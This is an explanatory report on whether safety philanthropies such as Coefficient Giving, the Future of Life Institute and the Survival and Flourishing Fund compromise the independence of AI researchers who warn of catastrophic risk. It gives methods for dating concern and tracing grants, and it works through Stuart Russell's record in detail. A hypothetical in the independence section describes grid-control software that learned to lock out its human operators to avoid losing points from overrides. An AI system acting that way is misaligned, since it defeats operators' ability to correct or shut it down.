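# Safety-philanthropy funding of established AI researchers after they voice concern about catastrophic risk

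## The claim of independent concern and the funders involved

Some of the best-known scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, and several of them have received research money from philanthropies that want to prevent one. The two leading cases are Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, whose research helped establish modern machine learning. Catastrophic risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction, mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Safety philanthropy means private giving whose stated purpose includes reducing that risk. The term excludes company research budgets, government grants and general science funding, even when they pay for safety work.

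The order in which the warnings and the money came matters because most people cannot judge the risk themselves. They have to rely on experts, and how much they should do so depends on how the experts formed their opinions. Suppose a scientist is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 2. If three such scientists reach their conclusions separately, the ratios multiply (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), and a listener who started with odds of 1 to 10 that the danger is real should now put them at 8 to 10. If the second and third scientists merely adopted the first's view, the ratio stays at 2 and the odds rise only to 2 to 10. Most real cases fall somewhere between. A scientist who reads a colleague's book, checks the argument and finds it sound adds some evidence, though less than if she had found the argument herself.

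A shared funder can weaken the evidence in a similar way. Three scientists whose laboratories depend on one donor may each have thought the matter through. But if each would have kept quiet about a change of mind for fear of losing the donor, the listener hears three warnings whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio then falls towards 1, the value at which the warnings provide no information about the danger.

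The claim of independent concern is usually that eminent scientists from outside the effective altruism movement, where much of the early worry about catastrophic risk arose, came to the same worry by themselves. The usual examples are Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who does not share their concern. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, traces the growth of that concern to the period after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The objection is that several of these scientists later took money from the movement's donors. Bengio's non-profit LawZero, for instance, is backed by Coefficient Giving, the largest of those donors. On this view, the scientists can no longer serve as independent confirmation of the movement's concerns.

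### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and who then try to act on the answer. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. The moral philosopher Peter Singer was an early inspiration, and his writings still influence many technology donors, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Members first favoured cheap health measures in poor countries. The same reasoning then led some to farm animals, which are very numerous and have few donors, and others to the risk of human extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all the lives that might have followed. Critics find some of this weighing of lives repellent. *How AI giants will reshape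 global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports sharp attacks on the movement from the Trump White House, which now give organisations a reason to avoid the name whatever they think of the ideas.

The movement has no membership list, but an organisation can have ties to it through its source of money, its staff and board, the groups it funds or its method of choosing causes. The main funders of AI safety differ in which of these ties they have.

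### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but Good Ventures continued to fund most of the grants it recommended. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

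The new name accompanied a plan to serve more donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, compared with over $4 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz since it began. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the outside money went mostly to global health. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore very probably still fund Coefficient Giving's AI grants.

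Its stated aim is to help others as much as it can with the resources it has. It compares causes using effective altruism's standard criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). AI safety has been one of its chosen causes since 2015. Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has also supported the effective altruism community itself, so the funder's tie to the movement is direct.

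The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a harder case. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy and makes grants, and it describes its mission as steering transformative technology, especially advanced AI, towards outcomes that are good for people. Elon Musk funded its first programme of academic grants in AI safety soon after it was founded in 2014. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made his gift in 2021. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on the watchdog site InfluenceWatch, puts the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. FLI is now funded largely by that gift, part of which serves as an endowment. According to FLI's *Finances*, Buterin has no role in its decisions, and FLI takes no money from AI companies, including Musk's.

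The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states on its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page that it is not affiliated with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks. There is no reason to doubt that FLI is formally separate, but it has had ties to the effective altruism movement and some funding from within it. When Open Philanthropy assessed FLI for a grant some years ago, its staff listed FLI's existing relationships with campus effective altruism groups among FLI's strengths. InfluenceWatch names Founders Pledge, which it classes as an effective altruism group, among FLI's past donors.

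Jaan Tallinn sits on FLI's board and has donated to FLI. He was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* page also lists him as a co-founder of FLI and a former investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind. In 2024 his donations funded $51 million in grants. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, given through another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. SFF's stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life.

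SFF evaluates applicants, and donors fund the resulting grants, since SFF has no large fund of its own. In 2025 twelve evaluators each estimated, for every applicant, how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator, software turned the estimates and weights into proposed grants, and Tallinn could then adjust the amounts. The evaluators can back projects outside his priorities and sometimes do.

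The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't mention effective altruism in its statement of purpose, but some of its grants go to the movement's own organisations. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* records $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025. The personal connections probably matter more. Andrew Critch, who set up SFF with Tallinn's support, also worked as a research scientist at Russell's centre in Berkeley. In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn explains that he found his collaborators in the San Francisco Bay Area and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because "almost all the people who knew anything about it" were there. People in a circle that small could pass their worries to a visiting professor in conversation, without any funding. This kind of influence, which can also come through a book, a conference or a student,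 is network contact, and it doesn't appear in a list of grants.

Since 2026, the SFF grant list has shown Moskovitz as a funder alongside Tallinn. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, so a researcher with grants from both organizations may have fewer independent funders than it seems.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, is the least connected of these funders to safety philanthropy. It mainly supports academic research, and its interest in AI is mostly in beneficial uses and in speeding up science. Only its grant programme for the science of AI safety comes close to the definition of safety philanthropy. The foundation did not grow out of effective altruism and has no formal tie to it, so its grantees are a useful comparison with researchers who do similar work on other donors' money.

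### How much money there is

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million | $63.6 million (main round only) | All causes, most of it AI |
| Future of Life Institute | $26.7 million | no figure yet | All grants to charities |
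| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | about $20 million expected | AI safety programme |

The 2025 column adds up to roughly $423 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for 83% of it. Nearly $10 million of the SFF figure depended on recipients finding matching donations elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's figure may leave out some of its work on AI policy, and a count of public grants from two of its broader funds comes to about $400 million. Other donors also fund the field, and the adviser Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025. Even with these caveats, one couple's fortune pays for most of the work.

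Funding has grown steeply since 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024, less than half the 2025 figure, and $352 million for August 2026 alone, more than for all of 2025. The staff are hurrying because they think transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because they want organisations ready to absorb new donors' money. They are also making decisions faster. Twelve days after his first conversation with the grantmaker, the mathematician and Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman got approval for $10 million towards an institute that will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. At that speed, a timeline that gives only the years of a warning and a grant can no longer show which came first.

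More money is probably coming. The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, as Pollard reports. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown, though Olson notes the founders' close ties to effective altruism. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, but that is company money, not safety philanthropy. A scientist who first voices alarm in 2027 will probably do so in a field where alarm attracts funding. That will make it harder to show that the prospect of money played no part than it was for someone who spoke up in 2013, when hardly any was available.

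### Independent origin and continued independence

People who argue about these grants often conflate two questions. The first, independent origin, is whether a researcher became concerned because of reasons or evidence that did not depend on the funders or the people around them. The second, continued independence, is whether the researcher, once funded, still says what he or she would have said without the money.

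A hypothetical engineer, Ilse Brandt, designs control software for power grids. In 2013 she notices that one of her programs has learned to lock out its human operators because it loses points whenever they override it. She writes a magazine essay arguing that a far more capable system with the same incentive might be impossible to switch off. She has read nothing on the subject and met nobody who has. Six years later a safety philanthropy offers her a laboratory and pays the salaries of nine people. In 2024 her own experiments persuade her that the problem is much easier than she had feared. She drafts an article saying so, then remembers that her grant is up for renewal in the spring. Although no one at the foundation has asked her for anything, she leaves the article unpublished and signs another open letter about the danger.

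Brandt's concern arose independently, and nothing after 2013 changes that. Her essay is as good evidence in 2024 as it was when she wrote it. The open letter provides almost no evidence, because she would have signed it whatever her experiments had shown. Counting her as a single "independent expert" therefore misjudges either the essay or the letter. A researcher may also pick up the concern at a workshop funded by a safety philanthropy, test it for years, and end up holding it for reasons that don't depend on any grant.

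The two questions also need different evidence. Dates do much to settle the first, because a grant made in 2019 did not produce an essay written in 2013, although they cannot rule out network contact or the hope of a future grant. They help much less with the second. Nobody can observe what Brandt would have published in 2024 without the laboratory, so the best available evidence is a comparison with researchers who had the same worries and no grant to lose.

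## How to date the concern and trace the money

It is easy to get both the warnings and the grants wrong in a timeline of one researcher. A belief forms gradually and mostly in private, and a grant can pass through several organisations before anyone spends it. It is best to date the belief before looking at any grants, because someone who already knows when the money arrived will be tempted to read ambiguous statements to fit the story.

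### Four dates for one belief

A researcher hears the argument for catastrophic risk, accepts it, says so in public and changes research topics. These events can be years apart and in a different order. Some scientists take on a safety project out of curiosity and become worried by what they find. Others worry for a decade but keep quiet because they expect colleagues to laugh at them.

The date a researcher first heard the argument matters mainly for tracing network contact, since it can show who passed the argument on. The date they accepted it matters most for judging whether the concern arose independently, but acceptance usually leaves no record. A public statement leaves the best record. A change of work also shows up clearly in papers and course lists, but it is weak evidence of belief because a grant can pay for it directly. A professor who starts publishing on AI safety the year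 after winning a safety grant may be doing what the application promised.

A sincere public warning gives the latest date by which the researcher accepted the concern. If the first warning came before any grant, acceptance did too. If it came after a grant, the order is unclear, because the researcher may have believed the warning for years before giving it, or the grant may have played a part. When such a warning dates from 2021, the accurate entry for acceptance is "by 2021", not "in 2021".

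The subject of the warning also matters. Suppose a roboticist signs a letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, publishes a study of racial bias in face recognition in 2017, receives a safety-philanthropy grant in 2019 and first warns in 2023 that people could lose control of advanced AI. The concern about catastrophic risk dates from 2023, four years after the grant. Counting the 2015 letter as the first warning would wrongly place that concern four years before the grant.

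You can avoid this mistake by looking at the harm the researcher describes. Biased hiring software can ruin careers, but it doesn't threaten to kill most people or end human control, so concern about it doesn't count. Many objections to autonomous weapons don't count either, because they are about who is accountable for a killing. But some critics argue that swarms of these weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb, and that concern does count because the definition of catastrophic risk includes mass death.

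One person can hold several of these worries at once, so a general reputation for worrying about AI would not show which came first. Stuart Russell, for example, leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), his review of the center's year, lists a January 2023 consultation with the British Foreign Office on existential risk, a February article in *Nature* calling for a ban on AI weapons, and research on the harms of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media.

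Grants can mislead in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the 37 winning projects included work on teaching machines what people prefer, on AI's economic effects and on keeping weapons under human control. Some winners may never have thought much about human extinction.

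### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence is a dated talk, set of slides or paper. Interviews come next, then the researcher's later recollections, and finally what other people say about the researcher.

A dated document records what a researcher said and when, but the date needs checking. Russell and his co-authors showed that a simple strategy could beat Go programs that no human can normally match. His *Progress Report* dates the preprint to February 2023 and lists the paper again under a conference later that year, but the preprint's serial number shows that the first version appeared in November 2022. The earliest version is the one to use when checking whether a researcher changed direction before a grant, though even that appears months after the decision to start the work.

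Interviews usually have a firm date, but the wording comes through a journalist, and editors write the headlines. The headline of a May 2023 *Times* interview has Russell comparing AI to an alien invasion. A reader would need the full text to tell whether he meant a loss of control or just a shock to society.

Recollections are less reliable because people tend to tidy up the story of how they changed their minds. A scientist accused of following the money also has a reason to remember being worried before the funding arrived. A recollection deserves more weight if it includes something others can check, such as a particular conference, or if it is awkward for the speaker. A professor who says a funder's employee persuaded her is probably telling the truth. Hearsay from admirers or critics is mostly useful as a hint about where to look.

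Hearing and accepting an argument are private events, so recollection is often the only evidence for them. Most timelines will therefore have firm dates for the public warning and the change of work, but much less certain dates for the two private events, which matter most in judging whether the concern arose independently. Where a recollection conflicts with a document, the document sets the latest possible date, and the recollection can only suggest an earlier one.

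### Where payments leave a record

Funders' own grant databases are the place to start. An entry usually gives the recipient, the amount, the month of the award and a sentence or two about the purpose. Some of Open Philanthropy's older entries also name the employee who investigated the grant and link to the proposal and budget. Entries often omit which researchers benefit and which account the money came from. Recipients may also check the text before publication, as both UC Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) did, so an entry's explanation of why a researcher deserved support is not independent.

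Charities in the United States must also file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It lists grants of more than $5,000 to other American organisations. The public version generally leaves out the names of the charity's own donors, so a search has to start from the donor's return. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a copy of BERI's return for 2023, shows $6.87 million in contributions as a single figure, with no donors listed.

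The same return identifies $586,336 of grantmaking in Europe only by region. This gap matters for scientists outside the United States, such as Bengio and Hinton in Canada. Returns are also filed late. BERI signed its 2023 return on 11 November 2024, so a gift from January 2023 would have taken 22 months to appear.

Grants from donor-advised funds are harder to trace because tax returns show the sponsoring charity as the giver. The donor pays money into an account at that charity and later recommends where it should go. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* uses tax records to list $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024. About 80% of that came from three organisations that sponsor such funds: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. The stated purposes are often as vague as "Public Safety" or "Education". BERI's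 total revenue over those years was about $24.6 million, so the list omits roughly a fifth of its income.

Recipients can fill some of these gaps. BERI's *Transparency* page may name the person who advised a fund instead of the fund's sponsor. But BERI names donors only with their permission and combines the rest into one total, and the list can lag behind the donations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, goes further by listing on its *Our funding* page a $600,000 gift that Jaan Tallinn made through a donor-advised fund in January 2025. Epoch AI's tax return alone would not have identified him as the donor.

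University announcements can show exactly where the money went. CHAI (2020) thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $799,000 to the UC Berkeley Foundation and $247,000 to BERI for its work with the centre. But universities write these notices to thank donors, so they have little reason to describe conditions on gifts or to mention gifts from people who prefer privacy. In May 2023, Russell's *Progress Report* mentioned only "independent donors" who shared the centre's aims.

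Acknowledgements in papers help connect money to particular people because they often list the grant that supported each author. But they cover only the work in that paper, so a general gift to a centre may never appear in them, and a grant for lectures or public campaigning won't.

The interests researchers are asked to disclose depend on where they publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to disclose who funded a paper and relevant financial ties from the previous three years. Many medical journals use a common disclosure form that covers the same three-year period. Under US rules for federally funded health research, scientists must tell their university about related outside income above $5,000, but the public sees only what the university judges to be a conflict of interest.

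No comparable rule covers open letters, podcasts or most television interviews, where many of the best-known warnings about catastrophic risk have appeared. The absence of a declaration is therefore very weak evidence about whether the person had funding.

### What each payment gives the researcher

Grants of the same size can put very different pressure on researchers. A useful test is to ask what a researcher would lose by publicly changing their mind.

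Personal income, the simplest case, includes salaries, consulting fees and cash prizes that the researcher keeps. These payments can matter even when they are small, and they may not appear in a grant database. For example, one applicant to the 2015 competition was already a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, which disclosed the connection without naming the person.

Money for the researcher's own laboratory pays for equipment and staff. It doesn't make anyone rich, but losing it can end a line of work. The pressure is greater when a philanthropy supports an institute that the researcher leads, because other people's jobs depend on the next renewal. Ilse Brandt, the hypothetical engineer with nine salaries to protect, was in that position.

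Support for students is harder to interpret. The professor gains help with research, but the stipend belongs to the student, who can sometimes take it elsewhere. A doctoral student who arrives with a safety fellowship has probably been thinking about catastrophic risk for some time and may persuade the professor to take it seriously. The fellowship therefore counts on the timeline as both a payment and a network contact.

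A philanthropy might also pay for publicity, such as a film or campaign that features a scientist, without giving the scientist anything. Such spending changes how many people hear the warning, and it favours scientists who already agree with the funder. Listeners may then overestimate how common the view is among experts, even if every featured scientist is sincere.

A search for a professor's university will find grants to the whole institution, but such a grant belongs on the professor's timeline only if there is evidence that the money reached the professor's work. Large universities employ thousands of academics, and a professor may not know that another department has received the money. A professor who gets none of it would lose nothing by disagreeing with the donor.

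### Other money and earlier contact

How much a researcher would lose also depends on who else pays for the work. A laboratory that gets 90% of its budget from government can survive losing a philanthropic grant, but one that gets 90% from a single philanthropy probably can't. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers may have had earlier government grants, but private donors were clearly important to the centre.

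The timeline should also include company money, such as consulting fees and shares. The direction of its influence is not obvious, because an AI company may prefer that academics it has ties to play down the danger, yet several company leaders have themselves warned of catastrophe. It makes sense to record these payments without assuming that they cancel out the philanthropic money.

Network contact before the first grant is harder to find because no one publishes a database of it. Conference programmes and lists of co-authors and former students may show it, and some funders disclose their staff's friendships. When Open Philanthropy helped fund the 2015 competition, it named Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as one of its main contacts. Dewey was highly involved in running the competition and was a friend and former colleague of an analyst who took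 part in the funding decision.

By 2017 Dewey was investigating grants for Open Philanthropy itself, including its first grant to BERI. The staff lists show that two separate organisations supporting AI safety relied partly on the same person's judgement, which the funders' names alone would not reveal.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI is a charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017 to help university groups working on existential risk. Its support for CHAI shows why a grant can be hard to trace. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* explains that an intermediary is useful because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. A funder pays BERI, which hires an engineer or buys computers for CHAI's researchers, so the university need not receive any money.

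| Funder | Date | Amount | What BERI would provide for CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff (also covers some of BERI's own core staff) |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $705,000 | Engineers for one year and other support for two |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Announced December 2020 | $247,000 | General collaboration |
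| Open Philanthropy | February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| Open Philanthropy | After February 2022 | $500,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 or 2024 | $365,000 | General collaboration |

These grants total about $3.6 million, in addition to the money philanthropies gave directly to Berkeley for the centre. They support an institute that Russell leads, with one grant going mainly to students, and none of the entries describes personal income for him.

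The true total is probably higher. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $150,000 in general support, and nobody outside BERI can tell how much of it helped CHAI. Founders Pledge's $881,000 grant in 2023 covered CHAI as well as a second collaboration and a training programme in London, with no breakdown among the three.

Counting all of BERI's income as support for CHAI would be a much bigger mistake. BERI spent $6.95 million in 2023, more than half of it on ML Alignment Theory Scholars, a training programme for new safety researchers. BERI also handles money for groups at other universities. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed it as the charity receiving $329,000 for a laboratory at the University of Chicago. The fund's table has separate columns for the donor, the group that benefits and the charity that receives the money, which makes such arrangements easier to follow.

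#### Names and missing grants

A good search covers the researcher's centre and any intermediary as well as the researcher's name. Searching for Russell would find Open Philanthropy's grant for CHAI's launch but miss at least five others, because none of the entries for the BERI grants to CHAI mentions him. Occasionally an entry does name the researcher, as Open Philanthropy's does for a $140,050 grant to BERI for work with the AI researcher David Krueger. When an entry names only a university, as one for the University of Toronto does without mentioning Hinton, the connection to a researcher still has to be proved.

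The grants listed in a charity's tax return can understate its support for a lab, because they leave out salaries and equipment that the charity pays for itself. Intellispect, which republishes charities' tax data, shows that BERI's grants to American organisations in 2022 came to $91,121, none of it for UC Berkeley, although BERI won more than $1.1 million that year for CHAI's computing cluster. BERI's 2023 return lists only $26,000 for the university. Both returns are consistent with BERI having supported CHAI heavily.

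Starting from the donor's side can also miss a grant. Grantable's tax data show only $307,000 from Good Ventures to BERI between 2020 and 2024, in two grants, neither for CHAI. The money for the cluster probably came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave BERI $5.2 million in 2022. Someone who searched the tax records for Good Ventures and CHAI might conclude that there was no grant. The right entry in such a case is "none found", followed by the places searched.

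#### The same money twice

Open Philanthropy recommended grants that other accounts paid, so one award can appear on two websites. The Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy sites both list the same $705,000 grant for BERI. Adding the two entries would count it twice, for a total of $1.41 million.

Regranting causes the same problem on a larger scale. In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 to fund more of the proposals in its grant competition. Researchers who won grants in that competition received money from a pool that included this contribution. Counting both Open Philanthropy's contribution and the institute's grants would inflate the total by almost $1.2 million.

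Funders and recipients sometimes list different amounts for the same grants. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's page lists $195,000 from the fund in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. Both pairs total $646,000, so these are almost certainly the same grants, which the fund divides by donor and Epoch AI divides by date.

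Grants listed under different names can also come from a single donor. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page lists more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund up to July 2022. Much of the money the fund distributes is Tallinn's. These totals help estimate BERI's income, but they do not show that two independent funders judged its work worthwhile.

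#### Dates and amounts that move

Open Philanthropy awarded its first BERI grant in July 2017, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the web page about it to 15 December. If a researcher who benefited from such a grant had first warned of catastrophe in October, using the announcement date would wrongly suggest that the warning came before the grant.

Even the award date can be too late for this purpose, because the hope of a grant can affect what people say. In the 2015 competition, applicants knew that money was available months before anyone won any. The Future of Life Institute held its conference in January, and Elon Musk announced his $10 million donation soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy told the institute around May that it planned to add at least $1 million, the review panel met in late June, and Open Philanthropy published its account in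 August. A timeline should therefore also record when funding first became a realistic prospect.

Some dates are missing or inconsistent. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page gives no award date for the $500,000 that supported CHAI's interns, and the description shows only that it followed another grant from February 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 grants* page includes support for BERI's work with CHAI, but the tax data list a $365,000 grant for the same purpose in 2024. These are probably the same grant, recorded in different accounting years.

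Funders also revise amounts after publication. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* page gives the current size of a large January 2021 grant to CHAI and notes that the figure changed in April 2024, but it doesn't give the earlier figure. Other people's older totals may therefore differ from the database even if they were correct when compiled. In other cases the cause of a discrepancy is unclear. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* page lists nearly $780,000 in funding for CHAI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but CHAI had announced $799,000. CHAI's own notice is the better source here, though the difference is too small to matter.

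Recipients occasionally give money back. BERI's 2023 tax return records $389,745 in returned grant funds, and in February 2024 the charity announced that it had returned everything it received from FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. An old list of awards would still include such money. The original award remains relevant to dating a researcher's concern because it created an expectation of support, but only money that was kept counts when judging how much the researcher later depended on the funder.

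### A blank timeline

Each date should come with the kind of evidence behind it, and should be a range if the evidence doesn't fix it exactly. Each payment should be listed with the original donor and any intermediary. An empty cell means nobody has established the answer.

| Event | Date or range | Evidence and its rank | Donor, route, amount and type of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with people already worried | | | Not applicable |
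| Heard the argument | | | Not applicable |
| Accepted it | | | Not applicable |
| Warned of catastrophic risk in public | | | Not applicable |
| Changed own work | | | Not applicable |
| Safety-philanthropy money became a realistic prospect | | | |
| First award | | | |
| First award announced | | | |
| Later awards, revisions and returned money | | | |
| Company and government funding over the same period | | | |

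## Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In 1995, Stuart Russell first asked in print what would happen if AI research succeeded. His first recorded grant from a safety philanthropy came twenty years later. He gave a worried answer in public in 2013, when very little such funding was available. A grant therefore did not cause his concern, but other people may have contributed to it, because by 2013 he already knew some of those who were most worried.

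### From a question to a warning

Russell and Peter Norvig called the last section of their 1995 textbook "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, his book on the risks of advanced AI, Russell (2019) traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar confuses a panel of rival literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell thought one could ask AI researchers a similar question.

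Russell's later slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, reproduce part of the textbook's discussion. It mentions two futurists, Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created something more intelligent. Russell and Norvig left this for readers to think about. The passage shows that Russell knew of the idea of machines replacing people, but not that he feared it. He told Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that dangerous systems had seemed very far off at the time and that he had expected researchers to find ways to prevent any harm. This recollection is fairly credible, since claiming that he had been worried all along would have flattered him more.

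The textbook's third edition, dated 2010, went further. It discussed AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that even a chess program could become dangerous if it were capable enough, and a proposal for "friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Russell has said that the people worrying about superhuman AI then were mostly from outside the field. He had evidently heard their arguments, but he says he became convinced about three years later.

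Russell held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014, according to O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell* page. He told Bomke the sabbatical gave him time to think about where AI was heading. Nobody had a real plan for building machines that equalled humans in every respect, but he could see how one might emerge, and he began to ask how people would stay in control. He writes that by 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

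Russell tells another story about Paris, this one about the origin of his proposed solution rather than of his worry. He was riding the Metro and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when he realized that AI should improve the quality of human experience but does not know what that is. The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* dates this to a winter evening in 2014. De Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, places it nearly ten years before an interview that can't be later than 2021, so around 2012. Using the anecdote to date Russell's concern could therefore introduce an error of two years.

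The earliest dated warning is much firmer and came on 9 August 2013, when Russell chaired a panel in Beijing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Russell then told the audience that nothing in history would compare with success in AI, which would be "perhaps the last event in human history". He asked the panel for the best and worst plausible outcomes and what researchers should do now. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembers about 45 minutes of intense but cordial discussion. The journal *Artificial Intelligence*, an ordinary academic source of funding, paid for the panel.

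In his book, Russell says he first tried out his ideas in public at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London in November 2013. His slides from Beijing, three months earlier, already contain that talk's most memorable line. He may have meant his first talk to people outside the field, but the slides show he was presenting the ideas by August 2013.

On 19 April 2014 the *Huffington Post* published an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The *Independent* ran it under Hawking's name as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The four argued that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all, and that dismissing the idea as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Russell describes himself as publicly committed from then on. The article is hard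 to read as a mere provocation to start a debate, as a sceptic could read the earlier slide with "perhaps" on it. Dating his warning from the article instead of the slide puts it eight months later, still about a year before his first grant.

That November, Russell (2014) published *Of myths and moonshine* on the website Edge.org. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), summarizes his argument that a convincing case for a more than infinitesimal chance that AI will end the world is enough to justify action, even without proof that it will. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values.

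In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and signed it first, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). The letter did not mention extinction, so signing it does not by itself show concern about catastrophic risk, but Russell had already stated his concern elsewhere. Elon Musk, the 37th signatory, paid for the research grants that followed, and about 300 groups had applied for them by the end of March. Any statement Russell made after that January came when funding was already a prospect.

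### The grants

Russell's first known award was about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and he already had ties to the people behind it. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark had written the first draft of the research priorities that accompanied the open letter. Tegmark was a founder of the institute, and Dewey helped run the competition. Krakovna (2015) described Russell as both a board member and a grant recipient in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, posted on the institute's website on 2 July 2015. She probably meant its scientific advisory board. These ties are relevant to how impartial the award was, but not to when his concern began.

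Much larger sums came after he founded CHAI in 2016.

| Donor | Date | Direct grant | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | Launching the centre |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Announced December 2020 | $799,000 | Not known | Supporting the centre |
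| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | Expanding research and student training |

The three Open Philanthropy grants total $17,710,796. The smallest, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), supplemented the launch funding. The 2021 grant renewed that launch funding at more than twice the annual rate, about $2.4 million compared with $1.1 million.

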